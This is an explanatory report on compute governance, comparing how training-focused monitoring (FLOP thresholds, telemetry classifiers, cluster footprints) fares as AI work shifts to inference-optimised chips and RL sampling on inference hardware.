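# Inference-optimised AI chips and the limits of monitoring based on training

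## What do compute monitors look for?

In AI policy, "compute" means computing power, which covers both specialised chips and the arithmetic they perform. Compute monitoring means tracking the chips, or records of their use, to find out who is building or running powerful AI systems. Some governments have written it into reporting rules, and researchers have proposed it as a way for countries to check each other's compliance with a future treaty. Most of these rules and proposals are designed to detect training, the computation that changes a model's weights to improve it. Inference, which means running a model with fixed weights to produce output, gets much less attention. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes present practice as "a governance of training".

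Chip makers now also design accelerators (chips specialised for AI arithmetic) mainly for inference, balancing memory, arithmetic and network for running models. Some of these inference-optimised chips can also train models. Whether a monitor detects work moving onto them depends on what it measures.

### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts each next token in a body of text, and every training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the chips multiply the input by the weights, layer after layer, to produce a prediction. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers from the error in that prediction, computing how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the error. In the weight update,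 a program called the optimiser shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A large run repeats these steps on new batches of text thousands or even millions of times. The weights do not fit on one chip, so many chips each hold a share and exchange results at every step.

Inference needs only the forward pass, which has two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the whole input in parallel. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time, and each new token depends on all those before it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of chip designs, explains that prefill is limited by arithmetic speed and decode by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. Prefill consists of large matrix multiplications that use each piece of data many times. Decode loads the weights from memory,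 uses them once for a single token, and then has to load them again, while the arithmetic units sit idle. Operators can serve many users in one batch, so that the chip loads the weights once for all of them. But each user's text has its own cache of intermediate results, and reading those caches takes bandwidth whatever the batch size.

Models that reason at length before answering spend most of their running time in decode, according to *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026). Training is more like prefill, because the chips process whole passages in parallel and do a lot of arithmetic for each byte they fetch from memory.

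### Counting the operations

The usual unit of AI computation is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the rules of thumb that most later estimates use. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, because for every matrix multiplication in the forward pass the chips do two in the backward pass, one to find the change in the weights and one to pass the error to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the same ratio. The weight update adds little to the total because it happens once per batch rather than once per token.

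Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens read or written

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. (Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula counts only those active weights.) Inference takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so it reaches the same total after about 60 trillion tokens, three times the number used in training. This ratio is the same for a model of any size. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would reach that total in two months without changing the model's weights.

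Converting such totals into a number of chips requires knowing a chip's speed in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the example run would need about 6,300 A100s for ten weeks. A real run would need more, since chips rarely sustain their peak speed.

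The rules omit the part of the computation that draws on the preceding text, which Kaplan and colleagues left out because it was small for the short texts they used. By their formula, its share grows with the length of the text. In a model that represents each token by 10,000 numbers, a context of 120,000 tokens would double the FLOP in the forward pass, although many newer designs reduce this effect. The rules also don't measure chip time, which is a more important limit for monitoring. A chip in decode spends much of its time waiting for memory, so a trillion FLOP of decode can occupy it far longer than a trillion FLOP of training.

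### Why early proposals chose training

Training became the target because one run took far more computation than one answer to a user, and few organisations could pay for it. Training did not use the most compute overall. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) stated that most AI compute already went to inference, and cited an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

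The largest training runs of the time used hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which left a physical footprint and generally required a sizable organisation. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built a detailed monitoring scheme on this fact. Shavit modelled it on nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of the same centrifuges. Each chip would occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, owners would keep records that explain those fingerprints, and a registry would list who held which chips. Inspectors would examine chips at random.

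Random inspections catch large training runs more easily than small ones. Suppose a run needs H FLOP and lasts T days, each chip performs *a* FLOP per day, and the owner has C chips. The run occupies at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly drawn chip belongs to it with a probability of at least H/(aTC). Shavit calculated that, for an owner of 100,000 NVIDIA H100s, a 90% chance of detecting a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP), would take about 24,300 inspections a year. A run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 771. Shavit estimated that catching runs of that larger size anywhere in the world, after several more years of chip production, would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

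Inference does not require the large concentration of chips that training does. Shavit pointed out that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer chips, because inference needs far less communication between chips. Enforcing rules on inference would have meant surveillance of personal computers, which Shavit rejected on ethical grounds. Sastry and colleagues expected some regulation of deployment but gave two reasons why it could not be enough. Regulators would struggle to find every running copy of a model, especially a stolen one. A model could also do widespread harm without being widely deployed. For example, a single copy could design a dangerous pathogen, and the design could then spread.

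The argument for writing training compute thresholds into law was somewhat different. Heim and Koessler reasoned that more training compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, which tends to make the model more capable, which in turn tends to make it riskier. None of these links is tight, and they called training compute a very crude proxy for risk. They therefore wanted thresholds to serve as an initial filter to pick out models for closer evaluation. Training compute is practical for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before a run starts and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model or the data. Cost also rises with compute (by their estimate, renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26), so small developers fall below the thresholds.

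They also argued that developers would find the measure hard to evade, since training with less compute produces a weaker model. This step is the most vulnerable to inference, because if extra computation at run time can make up for a smaller training run, developers can cut training compute and lose less capability. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could break the whole approach, though it also notes that with many techniques of the time, more inference stopped helping beyond a certain point. The early authors knew they were assuming that large training runs would remain important. Shavit reported intense disagreement about how long the most capable models would continue to require them, and Heim and Koessler allowed that pre-training, the single large run at the start of a model's development, might come to matter less to the finished model's capabilities.

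### Three kinds of training signature

A training signature is any feature by which a monitor recognises training. It can be a total number of operations set in law, a pattern in sensor readings, or the footprint of one large connected cluster. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for regulators, discusses methods for checking each. The three are easy to confuse because a frontier training run in 2024 showed all of them at once. With a shift to inference-optimised chips, they no longer reliably appear together.

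**The legal total** is the number of FLOP used to make one model. The example run above would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but not the 10^26 threshold in a US order that is no longer in force. Regulators mostly rely on developers to report the figure. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical means of verifying it. A cloud company can at least calculate an upper bound from its billing records by multiplying the number of chips a customer rented by their speed and the hours of use.

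The type of chip does not affect the training total. A training run on inference-optimised chips counts in full, provided someone reports it. The total leaves out computation that the law does not class as training, whichever chip it runs on. The example model's training total stays at 1.2 × 10^25 whether the model processes 60 trillion tokens or 600 trillion. The legal definition of training also differs slightly from the technical one. A recital of the EU's AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, includes the generation of synthetic data before a model's release, even though a model that generates such data is doing inference. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, since later fine-tuning usually added around 1%.

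Some monitors look for **the sensor pattern**, using physical measurements to infer whether a chip is training, running inference or doing something else. This is called workload classification, and agreements that restrict training but allow inference would depend on it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. According to the paper, the backward pass is the hardest feature to hide because it takes about twice the FLOP of the forward pass, and the energy this uses has to show up in some physical form. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses an external probe to record electrical activity, and finds that the optimiser's update of the weights makes training particularly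 recognisable. Both papers report overall accuracies of 97% or more.

The chip matters a good deal for this kind of monitor. Both classifiers were trained on data from GPUs, the general-purpose accelerators that do most training. A chip with a different memory system will draw power differently, so the classifiers would probably need new examples. Even between GPUs, accuracy often fell below 50% when Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on a consumer model and tested it on data-centre models. More examples do not help if the work really is inference, because the chip then performs no backward pass and no weight update. A classifier that labels the work inference is right, even if the output is later used to improve another model.

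**The cluster footprint** is the presence of very many chips on a fast shared network. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* predicted that frontier training would involve tens of thousands of accelerators in fairly constant use, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic with the outside world. Monitors can see the chips and the network in a customer's order before any work begins, and can also detect a large site from its power supply. The US order had a test of this kind, which covered clusters in a single data centre above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at its theoretical peak, would finish the example run in about 33 hours. The same cluster could instead be used only to answer users' questions, so the footprint doesn't show whether its owner is training a model.

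This signature is least reliable for inference. An operator can divide the chips into small groups, each just large enough to hold the model, and place them at different sites, since the groups exchange little data. But Sastry and colleagues noted that serving a frontier model to many users also takes centralised data centres with strong networks, so registering large sites would still cover many of the places where inference happens. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected large training runs to stay in a few large data centres as long as they are unrestricted. Under a ban, they thought, violators would spread the work over many smaller sites, and inspectors might have to monitor even those.

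## How do inference chips differ from training chips?

Designers of an AI accelerator must divide its area, power and cost among arithmetic units, memory and links to other chips. Training and inference need these in different proportions. The difference is clearest when comparing how much arithmetic a chip can do with how fast it can fetch data.

### Operations per byte

A matrix inside a language model might have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns of weights. At one byte per weight, it occupies 100 million bytes. To process a single token, the chip reads the whole matrix and performs 200 million FLOP, two for each weight, which is 2 FLOP per byte. In training or prefill, the chip might process 10,000 tokens together. This takes 2 trillion FLOP, but the chip still needs to read the matrix only once. It also reads 100 million bytes of inputs and writes 100 million bytes of results, which makes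 about 6,700 FLOP per byte.

A chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth is the number of operations it can do per byte it moves from memory. If the work needs fewer operations per byte than this, as decode does, the arithmetic units sit idle until more data arrives, and if it needs more, arithmetic speed is the limit.

In April 2026 Google announced two versions of its latest TPU (Tensor Processing Unit), the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists the 8t's peak speed as 12.6 PFLOPS (one PFLOPS is 10^15 FLOP per second) and its bandwidth as 6,528 GB per second, which gives about 1,930 FLOP per byte. The 8i has a lower peak speed, 10.1 PFLOPS, but a higher bandwidth, 8,601 GB per second, so its ratio is about 1,170. Both speeds are for FP4, which stores each number in 4 bits.

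NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), a chip for decode, is much further from the 8t. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) puts its speed at 1.2 PFLOPS in FP8, an 8-bit format, and NVIDIA lists its bandwidth as 150 TB per second. These figures give a ratio of 8 FLOP per byte.

The different formats make these ratios hard to compare directly, because a byte holds two FP4 weights but only one FP8 weight. A fairer comparison is the number of tokens that must share each reading of the weights to keep the arithmetic units busy. Each token needs 2 FLOP per weight, so:

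Tokens per reading = peak FLOP per byte ÷ (2 × weights per byte)

The TPU 8t needs about 480 tokens, the 8i about 290 and the LPU only 4. A training batch often contains millions of tokens, so the 8t's requirement is easy to meet. In decode, the tokens mostly have to come from different users, and waiting for hundreds of users to fill a batch slows the service for each of them. Operators can reduce the number of users needed with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass.

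The table extends the calculation to other companies' chips. It uses figures from ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) for OpenAI's first chip, from Microsoft for its Maia 200, and from the research group Epoch AI for the two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950.

| Chip | Peak arithmetic | Main memory | Bandwidth | FLOP per byte | Tokens per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
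| Google TPU 8t | 12.6 PFLOPS (FP4) | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 1,930 | 480 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 10.1 PFLOPS (FP4) | 216 GB | 7 TB/s | 1,440 | 360 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2 PFLOPS (FP4) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1,250 | 310 |
| Google TPU 8i | 10.1 PFLOPS (FP4) | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 1,170 | 290 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 13.4 PFLOPS (FP4) | 216 GiB | 15.4 TB/s | 870 | 220 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2 PFLOPS (FP4) | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 500 | 125 |
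| NVIDIA Groq 3 LPU | 1.2 PFLOPS (FP8) | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 8 | 4 |

Apart from the LPU's, the chips' ratios differ by less than a factor of four, and they don't neatly separate training chips from inference chips. The two Huawei chips have the same compute die and differ only in memory. Huawei intends the 950PR, which has the higher ratio, for prefill. Tom's Hardware describes the 950DT, whose ratio is less than half that of the TPU 8i, as a chip for both decode and training. Jalapeño, which OpenAI built for inference, has a higher peak speed than Google's training chip.

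Peak speed is also a poor guide to what the LPU can do. Google's engineers say that FP4 doubles the 8t's arithmetic speed, so at 8 bits the 8t should reach about 6.3 PFLOPS, five times the LPU's speed. But the LPU has 23 times the 8t's bandwidth. A monitor that ranked chips by operations per second would put the LPU near the bottom, even though it is exceptionally fast at decode.

These ratios leave out several practical factors, such as the bandwidth that users' caches take up. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which use only a few blocks of their weights for each token, so they need a larger batch to give every block enough tokens. Communication between chips also adds delay. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, OpenAI calculated that the combined bandwidth of 128 Jalapeño chips would allow 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for each user without speculative decoding,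 but acknowledged that the real system was well below that.

### Memory and network

Most AI accelerators keep the model's weights in HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which sits in stacks beside the processor. They also have some SRAM, a faster memory on the chip itself that takes up far more area per byte. The TPU 8i has 384 MB of SRAM, three times as much as the 8t, so more of the users' caches can stay on the chip during decode. The LPU has no HBM. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* (2026) reports that the LPU's 500 MB of SRAM delivers data about seven times as fast as the HBM of NVIDIA's Rubin GPU. The Rubin's HBM holds 288 GB, nearly 600 times as much as the LPU's SRAM.

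Training and inference chips are also networked differently. Google connects up to 9,600 TPU 8t chips into one "superpod" as a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid in which each row loops back to its start. This works well for conventional training, where chips mainly exchange data with their neighbours. In a mixture of experts, a token may need weights on any chip, and a message can take up to 16 steps to cross a torus of 1,024 chips. The TPU 8i uses a layout called Boardfly, which cuts the maximum to seven steps by adding direct links between distant groups of chips. Boardfly pods are much smaller, with up to 1,152 chips, of which 1,024 are active.

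A full 8t superpod reaches 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, based on its number of chips and their peak FP4 speed. This is slightly above the former US threshold for clusters. An 8i pod reaches about 10^19, so it would take about ten of them in one data centre to exceed that threshold. The largest systems differ even more in scale, since Google's network for the 8t can join over 134,000 chips in a single fabric.

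Other inference chips also come in large clusters. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes groups of up to 6,144 chips, which would have a combined peak of about 6 × 10^19 operations per second. OpenAI's system connects up to 2,048 Jalapeño chips, but each chip's links run at 600 GB per second within its local group of 128 and only 200 GB per second across the whole system. An inspector could therefore learn something from how much a cluster's bandwidth drops outside local groups, as well as from the number of chips.

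### Which of these chips can train?

General-purpose GPUs can handle both training and inference. A data centre full of Rubin GPUs can train a model one month and serve it the next with a change of software. AMD has an agreement with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 GPUs for both purposes.

Several chips advertised for inference can also train models. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, writes that both of Google's new chips, the 8t and the 8i, "can run various workloads" and that specialisation makes them more efficient. Google recommends the 8i for post-training, the stage after pre-training, as well as for serving users. An 8i pod has enough memory to train a large model. Its 1,024 active chips have about 295 TB of HBM, and a trillion-parameter model needs around 16 TB for its weights and the other numbers that a common training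 method keeps for each weight. The pod could also do pre-training, though it would be slower and more expensive than the same number of 8t chips.

Microsoft designed Maia 200 for inference, though it also plans to use the chip in developing its next models. Amazon uses its main accelerator, Trainium, for both training and inference. Microsoft says Maia 200 has three times the FP4 speed of the third-generation Trainium, which would put the Amazon chip at around 3.4 PFLOPS. Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference* reports that Meta's MTIA 300 already trains the models that rank and recommend content, while the later MTIA 450 and 500 are mainly for inference. Meta considers HBM bandwidth the most important factor in generative AI inference, and it doubled this bandwidth between the MTIA 400 and 450.

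Jalapeño is harder to classify. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not design the chip for training and still depends heavily on NVIDIA and others. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* calls it "inference only". Yet it has as much HBM as the TPU 8t and more than twice the bandwidth, and its memory and peak speed do not rule out the backward pass. The more likely obstacles to training are the modest network between groups of chips, slower arithmetic in the higher-precision formats that training often needs, and the lack of training software. OpenAI could change the software without changing the chip. Knowing that the chip was not designed for training therefore gives a monitor less assurance than knowing that it cannot train.

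Keeping the weights in SRAM doesn't prevent training either, if the chip has enough memory. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM, and AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that customers can train on it.

**The Groq LPU** is a co-processor for decode that NVIDIA sells for use with Rubin GPUs. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) reports that the GPUs handle prefill and the attention part of decode, which draws information from the preceding text, while the LPUs handle most of the rest of decode. The two kinds of chip pass results back and forth for every token. A full rack of 256 LPUs has 128 GB of SRAM, less than a single Rubin GPU has in HBM.

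Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measured a rack of LPUs at 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter open model, with 100,000 tokens of context. NVIDIA describes this as four times the speed of the nearest competitor. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* cautions that NVIDIA's result came from a private test system, while the competing figures came from services already open to customers. ServeTheHome reports that GPUs alone remain more efficient when an operator wants as many tokens as possible and can tolerate delay, so LPUs would be a poor choice for bulk generation overnight.

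Large-scale training on LPUs is impractical, as the following example shows. Running a model that has 100 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token requires 100 GB of memory for the weights, at one byte each. That takes 200 LPUs, which fit in one rack.

A common method for training the same model stores 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for the gradient (the result of the backward pass), and twelve for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages. The total is 1.6 TB, which would fill all the SRAM of 3,200 LPUs, or twelve and a half racks. Eight TPU 8t chips could hold it. A trillion-parameter model would need 32,000 LPUs or 75 TPUs.

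That leaves no room for the intermediate results that the chips must save from the forward pass for the backward pass. Suppose the model has 80 layers and the chips save only 10,000 two-byte numbers per token at each layer, recomputing everything else. Each token then takes 1.6 MB, and a passage of 8,000 tokens takes 12.8 GB, or the memory of another 26 LPUs. Training usually processes many passages in each batch, although the chips can work through them in smaller groups.

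LPUs can do arithmetic fast enough for training. At their theoretical peak, 3,200 LPUs could perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the total in the earlier example run, in about 36 days. An operator could also move the optimiser's numbers into the 12 TB of ordinary DDR5 memory in each rack, but the chips would then have to wait for much slower memory. Training on LPUs is therefore physically possible, but a very poor use of them.

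A site with LPUs will normally still be able to train models, because it will also have GPUs. More Than Moore reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, spoke of installations with up to 25% Groq chips. At 25%, a site would have three other accelerators for every LPU.

Power sensors may also reveal less about what an LPU is running. Its compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, fixes the timing of every operation in advance. The rack can therefore prepare for changes in power demand, and ServeTheHome reports a 60% reduction in voltage droop, the brief dips in voltage that sudden demand causes. Smoother power would probably give a workload classifier less information.

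**Chips with a fixed model** are the most specialised. Taalas, a Canadian start-up founded in 2023, builds a model's weights permanently into the silicon. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, its chief executive, Bajic, introduces the company's first product, the HC1, which runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Taalas puts its speed at 17,000 tokens per second for one user. A chip that had to fetch the model's 8 billion weights, at half a byte each, from memory for every token would need a bandwidth of 68 TB per second to match that speed, three times that of a Rubin GPU. The HC1 doesn't need to fetch them, because the circuit that stores a weight also performs the multiplication.

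The HC1 has some SRAM, which holds the user's text and small adapters (sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour). But its 8 billion main weights are fixed at manufacture, so the chip cannot pre-train a model or fully update one. It is the only type of chip discussed here whose physical design rules out such training. The fixed weights would also simplify inspection, because an inspector who identified the chip would know which model it runs, apart from any adapter.

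Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months. It changes only two of the chip's metal layers, according to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*. Bajic told The Next Platform (2026) that the next generation could hold 20 billion parameters per chip, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 50 chips. The analysts Network World interviewed expected demand mainly from companies with large, stable workloads, because customers who want a newer model have to buy new hardware. Frontier developers replace their models often, so fixed chips are poorly suited to much of their work.

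### Is production shifting?

Companies are certainly designing more chips for inference. The number they are making is less certain, and the fraction of AI computation that now runs on these chips is even less certain.

The strongest evidence concerns chips already in production or use. In August 2026 NVIDIA announced that its LPU racks were in full production and named Nebius as the first AI cloud company to adopt them. Microsoft has installed Maia 200 in a data centre near Des Moines, Iowa, with a site near Phoenix, Arizona, to follow. Taalas has opened the HC1 to developers as a test service, but heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the chip as a technology demonstrator. Meta reports the largest number, hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips in production, according to StorageReview. The first MTIA generations were for ranking and recommendation, so that total is weak evidence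 about inference for language models.

Other chips had not yet launched when the companies announced them. In April, Google expected to make both new TPUs generally available later in 2026. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) puts the start of deployment at the end of 2026, and Axios reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems that year and more in 2027. Meta plans to deploy the MTIA 450 in early 2027 and the 500 later that year. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026.

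Such plans often change. In September 2025 NVIDIA announced the Rubin CPX, a GPU designed for prefill, for release by the end of 2026. By March 2026 it had put the product on hold to concentrate on LPUs, according to CRN. Huawei's first card with the 950PR ran at 1.56 PFLOPS and had 112 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with 2 PFLOPS and 128 GB on Huawei's roadmap. Estimates of future capacity based on these announcements would have been wrong in both cases.

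Shipment figures for the LPU are scarce. 3DTested, a hardware site, reports that Samsung increased production from roughly 9,000 wafers to about 15,000 as it moved from samples to commercial output, and that Amazon will deploy LPUs alongside more than a million NVIDIA GPUs. This is weak evidence of volume because the report doesn't name Samsung or NVIDIA as its source, and calculating the number of chips from a wafer count also requires the size of each chip and the share that work.

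There is better evidence about how the chips are made. SamMobile (2026) reports that Samsung manufactures the LPU on its 4-nanometre process, and TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes the design as having no HBM. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Jalapeño and Maia 200 on its 3-nanometre process, and both use HBM. If OpenAI or Microsoft orders more of them, it uses scarce supplies that could otherwise go into training chips. More LPUs can add to the world's AI capacity without using any HBM, so a monitor who estimated that capacity from HBM sales would miss them.

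The companies have a clear economic reason to continue. OpenAI tested Jalapeño on three open models with a public benchmark and found that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as the NVIDIA systems it chose for comparison. These are the developer's own measurements, and they use each chip's rated power rather than the power it drew. Training hardware is also improving quickly, by Google's account. The company advertises that the 8t delivers up to 2.7 times the performance per dollar of its previous TPU for large-scale training, and that the 8i delivers up to 1.8 times for inference.

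Public evidence on the share of computation that goes to inference consists mostly of company statements. Amazon's estimate of 90%, which Sastry and colleagues cited, predates all these chips. AMD told customers in July 2026 that demand was moving from training to inference and agents (Chen, 2026, *AMD says AI shift to inference and agents will reshape data centers*), but it was launching products for that market at the time. Even an accurate share would not show how much work had moved to specialised chips, because general-purpose GPUs still do much of the world's inference. An operator can switch thousands of these GPUs from training to inference without buying new hardware, so the switch would not appear in chip sales.

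## Can inference chips help to train a model?

Yes, because training a modern model involves a great deal of inference. After pre-training, developers usually put a model through reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts (called rollouts), and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The model writes rollouts one token at a time, as it would for a customer, so a developer can generate them on inference chips and keep training chips for the weight updates.

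### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large run of this kind. Beam is a mixture of experts with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for each token. Its main RL run lasted about four weeks and used two separate pools of GPUs. At their largest, the pools had 8,576 GPUs producing rollouts and 1,920 updating the weights.

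The loop starts with sampling. Inference servers hold a copy of the current weights and receive tasks, such as a bug to fix in a piece of software. The model reasons, runs a command in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), reads the result and continues until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. It makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each task. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that their production runs usually used 16 rollouts per task.

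The next step is to score the rollouts. Ordinary processors can run tests on the submitted code. Reflection AI also used a judge, a separate model with fixed weights, to look for cheating in rollouts that had passed their tests. Running the judge is also inference, and the judge had its own servers.

The trainers then update the weights. In a common method called GRPO, they compare each rollout's score with the average for the same task. They run the rollouts through the model again, forward and backward, and the optimiser makes the tokens of better-than-average rollouts more likely and those of worse ones less likely. The weight update is the only step that needs a backward pass.

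Finally, the inference servers fetch the new weights from the trainers' memory and continue sampling. Waiting for every rollout to finish first would waste a lot of time. Half of Beam's rollouts finished within about 12 minutes, but about 2% took over an hour. The servers therefore switched to the new weights mid-rollout. By the time the trainers used a token, the model version that generated it was on average five updates old.

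### Which chips can do the sampling?

Google designed the TPU 8i partly for this job. Gupta and Mugazambi call it "the sampling and serving specialist", and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes it as "optimized for inference and reinforcement learning". The chip has a unit that combines results from different cores during decode, and Google says this unit cuts the delay of that step to a fifth. These statements describe intended use, though, and Google Cloud still lists the chip as coming soon.

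Beam's two pools used the same type of GPU, so that run separated the two kinds of work without using different chips for them. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does use different chips. It updates the weights on NVIDIA H800s and can sample on H20s, which have 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed but 20% more memory bandwidth, at about a third of the cost. The paper compares six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On maths problems with long reasoning, the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s. On a game with many short turns, the H800s took as little as 53% as long as the H20s, because the model repeatedly had to process new input and prefill made up most of the work. Alibaba used the system for a week to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 GPUs.

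Even cheap chips can be useful for sampling in RL training. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, combined H800s with two less powerful accelerators for this purpose. The cheaper of the two costs $0.22 an hour and has a quarter of the bandwidth of an H800, which costs $2.00 an hour. Their scheduler tends to move long rollouts to the high-bandwidth chips and keep large batches of short ones on the others. This raised throughput by up to 48% over the best alternative they tested. They expect large RL jobs to outgrow single clusters and use whatever chips are available elsewhere.

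More specialised chips could do some of the work. An operator can load new weights into the SRAM of a Groq LPU, and the chip's speed would suit the few long rollouts that delay an update, though GPUs are more efficient for the other rollouts. Taalas's chips could not sample from a model whose main weights keep changing, but they could run a judge model whose weights stay fixed.

Mixing chips can also make the update less effective, because different chips and number formats round differently. The update works best when the trainers and the samplers compute nearly the same probability for each token. Reflection AI found small discrepancies even with identical GPUs, and used 32-bit precision for the most sensitive calculations in both pools to reduce them. Samplers that get most of their speed from 4-bit arithmetic would probably make the discrepancies larger.

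The connection between the pools can be much slower than the networks inside them. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an RL run that updated a 397-billion-parameter model 1,000 times in about five days, or once every seven minutes. At two bytes per weight, each new version is about 800 GB, so a link of 2 GB per second could deliver it before the next one was ready. Gao and colleagues reached that rate over an ordinary TCP connection between a training cluster and an inference cluster, moving a 61 GB model in 30 seconds. The samplers could therefore be in a different data centre from the trainers.

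### How much of the work is sampling?

Suppose the trainers use every sampled token exactly once. Sampling takes 2 FLOP per parameter and the update takes 6, so sampling makes up a quarter of the operations. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts the cost of RL in the same way. Chip time also depends on utilisation, the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve:

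Chip time for sampling ∝ 2 ÷ sampling utilisation

Chip time for updates ∝ 6 ÷ update utilisation

If utilisation is 5% for sampling and 40% for updates, sampling and updates take chip time in a ratio of 40 to 15, so sampling takes 73% of the total.

Few measurements of sampling utilisation have been published. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each GPU performed 13.7 trillion operations per second while most of a batch was still running, and 0.11 trillion near the end, when few rollouts remained. The GPUs were NVIDIA A40s, which have a peak of about 150 trillion, so utilisation fell from 9% to less than 0.1%. Only one rollout was still running for at least 46% of the sampling time, which implies that utilisation averaged no more than about 5%. The A40 is an old chip, however, and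 systems like Beam's avoid much of this waste by starting new rollouts as others finish.

Figures for training vary widely. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% for pre-training on H100s. Reflection AI reports 21% for Beam's pre-training, and 13.7% and 7.7% for two later stages with longer texts. It gives no figure for the RL updates, but they also involved long texts, so the lower numbers are probably a better guide to them. The table shows the share of chip time that sampling would take at each level.

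| Update utilisation | Sampling at 1% | Sampling at 5% | Sampling at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% (pre-training on H100s) | 95% | 79% | 67% |
| 40% (assumed above) | 93% | 73% | 60% |
| 21% (Beam, pre-training) | 88% | 58% | 44% |
| 13.7% (Beam, longer texts) | 82% | 48% | 34% |
| 7.7% (Beam, longest texts) | 72% | 34% | 22% |

Beam's actual division of chips falls towards the high end. It had between 3.9 and 5.4 inference GPUs for each training GPU, so sampling had 80% to 84% of the chips. If the trainers ran at 7.7% to 13.7% utilisation, the formula puts sampling utilisation at only about 0.5% to 1.2%. The true figure is probably higher, because the formula leaves out some of the samplers' work. For example, they reprocessed earlier text after each change of weights, and they generated some rollouts that ran past a deadline and went unused.

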